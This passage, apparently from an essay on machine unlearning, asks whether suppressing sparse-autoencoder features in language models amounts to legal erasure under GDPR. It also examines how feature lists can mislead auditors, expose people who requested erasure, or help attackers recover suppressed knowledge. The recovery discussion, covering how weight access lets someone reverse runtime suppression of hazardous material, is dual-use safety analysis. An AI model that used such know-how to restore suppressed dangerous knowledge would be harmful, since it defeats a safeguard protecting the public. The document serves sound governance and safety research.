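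Barez and colleagues consider audit protocols with different levels of model access essential to unlearning. They see promise in tracking how unlearning affects a model's features, but consider turning this into a practical and efficient procedure an open challenge.

### A person who asked for erasure

Someone who has asked a company to erase their data must decide whether to accept its answer or complain to a regulator. The record could at most show that the company acted on features that respond to text about them. Often it couldn't show this, because an ordinary dictionary may have no feature for one person, as the experiments on invented authors showed.

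The European Data Protection Board brings together the authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its report *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (2025) divides erasure into deleting the personal data used for training and deleting that data's influence on the model. A list of suppressed features is no evidence about the first task and only indirect evidence about the second. A person who requests erasure would also need confirmation that the company had deleted the training data, and tests for information about them that remains in the model.

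Whether suppression can count as erasure is unsettled, but CNIL, the French data protection authority, has come close to accepting it as a substitute. Hunton's *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on AI and GDPR*, a law firm's summary, explains that people can exercise their rights over the model as well as the training data, unless the model counts as anonymous. CNIL's usual remedy is retraining, which a company may do periodically to handle many requests at once. Where retraining would be disproportionate, companies must put robust filters or other measures on the output, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. Suppression is therefore an acceptable response in some cases, though it is still not erasure. A clamp works inside the model rather than on its output, but like a filter, it leaves the weights unchanged.

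Regulators also disagree about whether a model contains any personal data to erase. CNIL's *AI and GDPR* states that a large language model may contain personal data. According to Legal Layer's newsletter article *How Do You Delete a User From a Model You Already Fine-Tuned?*, the Hamburg authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that such a model does not store personal data in the relevant sense. Under that view, a request for erasure would not apply to the model's features.

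Commentators also disagree. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* considers it debatable whether approximate unlearning meets the standard of complete and permanent erasure found in some privacy laws, and calls output filtering an imperfect solution. The IAPP opinion piece *Why data subjects' rights to LLM training data are not relevant* argues that people's real protection comes from output safeguards and from removing identities before training. It points out that deleting someone's data from the training set doesn't change an existing model. That is a fair objection to deleting only the data, but it doesn't show that output safeguards satisfy a right to erasure.

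*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) proposes reserving "unlearning" for methods that change a model's parameters, including by adding new ones, and having regulators evaluate output suppression separately. CRISP would count as unlearning under this definition, but a clamp would not. Even this stricter definition doesn't guarantee removal, because CRISP leaves the original weights frozen.

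Barez and colleagues point out that data is legally either deleted or not, whereas unlearning comes in degrees and existing checks give only probabilistic guarantees. A company that clamps features should therefore tell the person that it has suppressed output about them but has not changed the weights.

### Taking a tidy list for proof

The most likely danger is that people will read a list of named features as a list of what the model has lost. A regulator who sees that the strength of a "viral infections" feature fell from 8.1 before training to 0.0 afterwards could easily conclude that the model no longer knows about viral infections.

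A calculation with invented numbers shows how little that conclusion may be worth. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a method removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. The listed features would be weak in 99% of cases of removal and in 95% of cases of suppression, since the training pushed them down either way. Finding them weak raises the probability of removal from 50% to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

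Now suppose the auditor asks new questions in several languages, and the model fails them in 90% of cases of removal but only 30% of cases of suppression. Starting again from 50%, failure raises the probability of removal to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 75%. This failure is much stronger evidence than the feature list, even though the list looks more detailed.

Researchers can overstate their results in a similar way. Goel and colleagues warn that output scores create a "false sense of privacy". They suggest that near-zero residual knowledge could serve as a certificate of unlearning, but concede in their limitations section that the method cannot certify anything.

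A defender of feature records could reply that benchmark scores already mislead people, and that a list at least gives a sceptic something to investigate. This is a good reason to keep the record, provided that the company also publishes the results that would count against it, including the effect of suppressing random features, the reconstruction error on the forget set, and the number of empty or garbled answers. Feature names might still persuade people more than a score does, and readers might skip the extra figures. An experiment could settle this by giving two groups of auditors the same test results, adding a feature list for only one group, and comparing their confidence.

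### Revealing what someone wanted forgotten

A list of suppressed features also shows what someone considered dangerous or private. Disclosing broad subjects such as virology matters little, because the subjects in WMDP are already public. A detailed list could reveal more if a company's specialists had identified a risk that outsiders had not noticed. In a copyright case, the list might reveal which publisher had complained.

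The problem is worst for individuals. Zehavi and colleagues trained a dictionary to have features for particular authors, and a company that did the same for people who had asked it to forget them would have a feature for each person or small group. Removing the names from the labels wouldn't be enough, because the texts that activate a feature can identify the person. Comparing successive versions of the record could be equally revealing. If a politician complained about a model in March and a new suppressed feature appeared in April, a reader could guess the connection.

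CNIL's recommendations bear on this indirectly. PPC Land reports that CNIL would rather have general rules against producing personal data than blacklists of people who have exercised their rights. A list with one suppressed feature per person is in effect such a blacklist. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* adds that an organisation need not retain identifying data solely so that people can exercise their rights later. But a company that relies on suppression may need to keep a record of whom to suppress, because each newly trained model will have different features and someone will have to find the right ones again. A general rule would avoid the need for this record because it would apply to people whether or not they had complained.

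Keeping the record secret may not fully hide a request either. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment with invented authors. After unlearning, the model's activations for retained authors were still similar to those for authors it had never seen, but its activations for the forgotten authors had moved far from both. Someone with access to the activations might therefore be able to tell that a person had been the subject of a request without seeing a feature list.

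The law sometimes requires limited disclosure. Ren and colleagues note that if a company has made a person's data public, Article 17 of the GDPR requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others who process the data that the person wants it erased. This duty is only to inform those others, so it gives no reason to publish the request. A company could show people the entries about themselves, give an auditor confidential access to the whole record, and publish only the number of requests.

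### Helping someone recover the knowledge

A record of where a model's knowledge was suppressed might help someone recover that knowledge. *Reviving Your MNEME* acknowledges in its ethics statement that any interpretability tool could be misused to "probe or extract sensitive information" from models. Goel and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk with their audit.

How much the record would help an attacker depends on how the company suppressed the knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues write that malicious actors with access to a model's parameters can bypass or reverse interventions that act only while the model runs. These attackers don't need the record, because they already have the original weights. If the company changed the weights by fine-tuning, the record might give attackers some idea of where to look.

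One reply is that others can already compute similar lists. Ashuach and colleagues used open models, public dictionaries and the public labels on Neuronpedia, and they published their selection rule. Anyone with the same forget and retain sets could repeat the selection, so withholding CRISP's list would protect very little. The original models are also public, so someone who wants the knowledge has no reason to repair the unlearned copy.

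That reply fails if a company publishes only the unlearned weights and keeps the original model private. Outsiders then can't run the original to see which features used to be strong, but the company's record would reveal them. The reply is also weaker if the forget set is private or if the company trained its own dictionary, as Zehavi and colleagues did. The record is more sensitive in these cases because outsiders are less able to reconstruct it.

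The record may still be of limited practical use to people trying to recover the forgotten knowledge. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which changing randomly chosen parameters produced forgetting as effective as changing those thought to store the knowledge. Location might therefore matter little for recovery too, but the study did not examine features or test recovery. Researchers could measure the risk with harmless material, such as TOFU's invented authors, by comparing how much people recover with and without the record.

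### What to share, and with whom

How much a developer should disclose depends on whether outsiders can run the model themselves. People who can reach a model only through a company's interface usually can't see its activations, and *Reviving Your MNEME* gives this as a reason for not applying its method to GPT-4o. These outsiders would find a published list of suppressed features hard to misuse, but they couldn't verify it either. If the weights are public, outsiders can both verify the list and misuse it. Nobody has tried the division proposed below.

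| Material | Model behind an interface | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Category summaries, such as "virology" | Public, unless they identify a person or a complainant | Public, with the same exception |
| Full lists, with labels and strengths | Auditors only | Public if the original model, dictionary and forget set are public, otherwise auditors only |
| Feature directions | Auditors only, on the company's computers | Already available if the dictionary is public, otherwise auditors only |

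Users need only category summaries to see where a model may have become unreliable. If a hospital learns that a company has suppressed virology features, it can test the model on infections before relying on it. With full lists, other researchers can criticise the selection and look for labels that seem out of place. Features tied to individuals should stay out of any public list.

An auditor needs the encoder and the feature directions to check that a feature responds to the texts the company claims it does, and to measure the effect of suppressing it. The directions are also the most useful part of the record for anyone who wants to intervene on the model, so a company should be more cautious about publishing them than about publishing the labels.

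Companies sometimes release the weights of a model they first offered only through an interface, and weights can also leak. A list of suppressed features that was harmless while only the company had the weights may then help an attacker, and the company can't withdraw it. Companies therefore have reason to publish category summaries first and more detail later if that proves safe. Barez and colleagues argue that knowledge of security vulnerabilities may be appropriate for professionals but dangerous elsewhere, and that access should depend on context. Access to a detailed record of what a company has suppressed should depend on context too.
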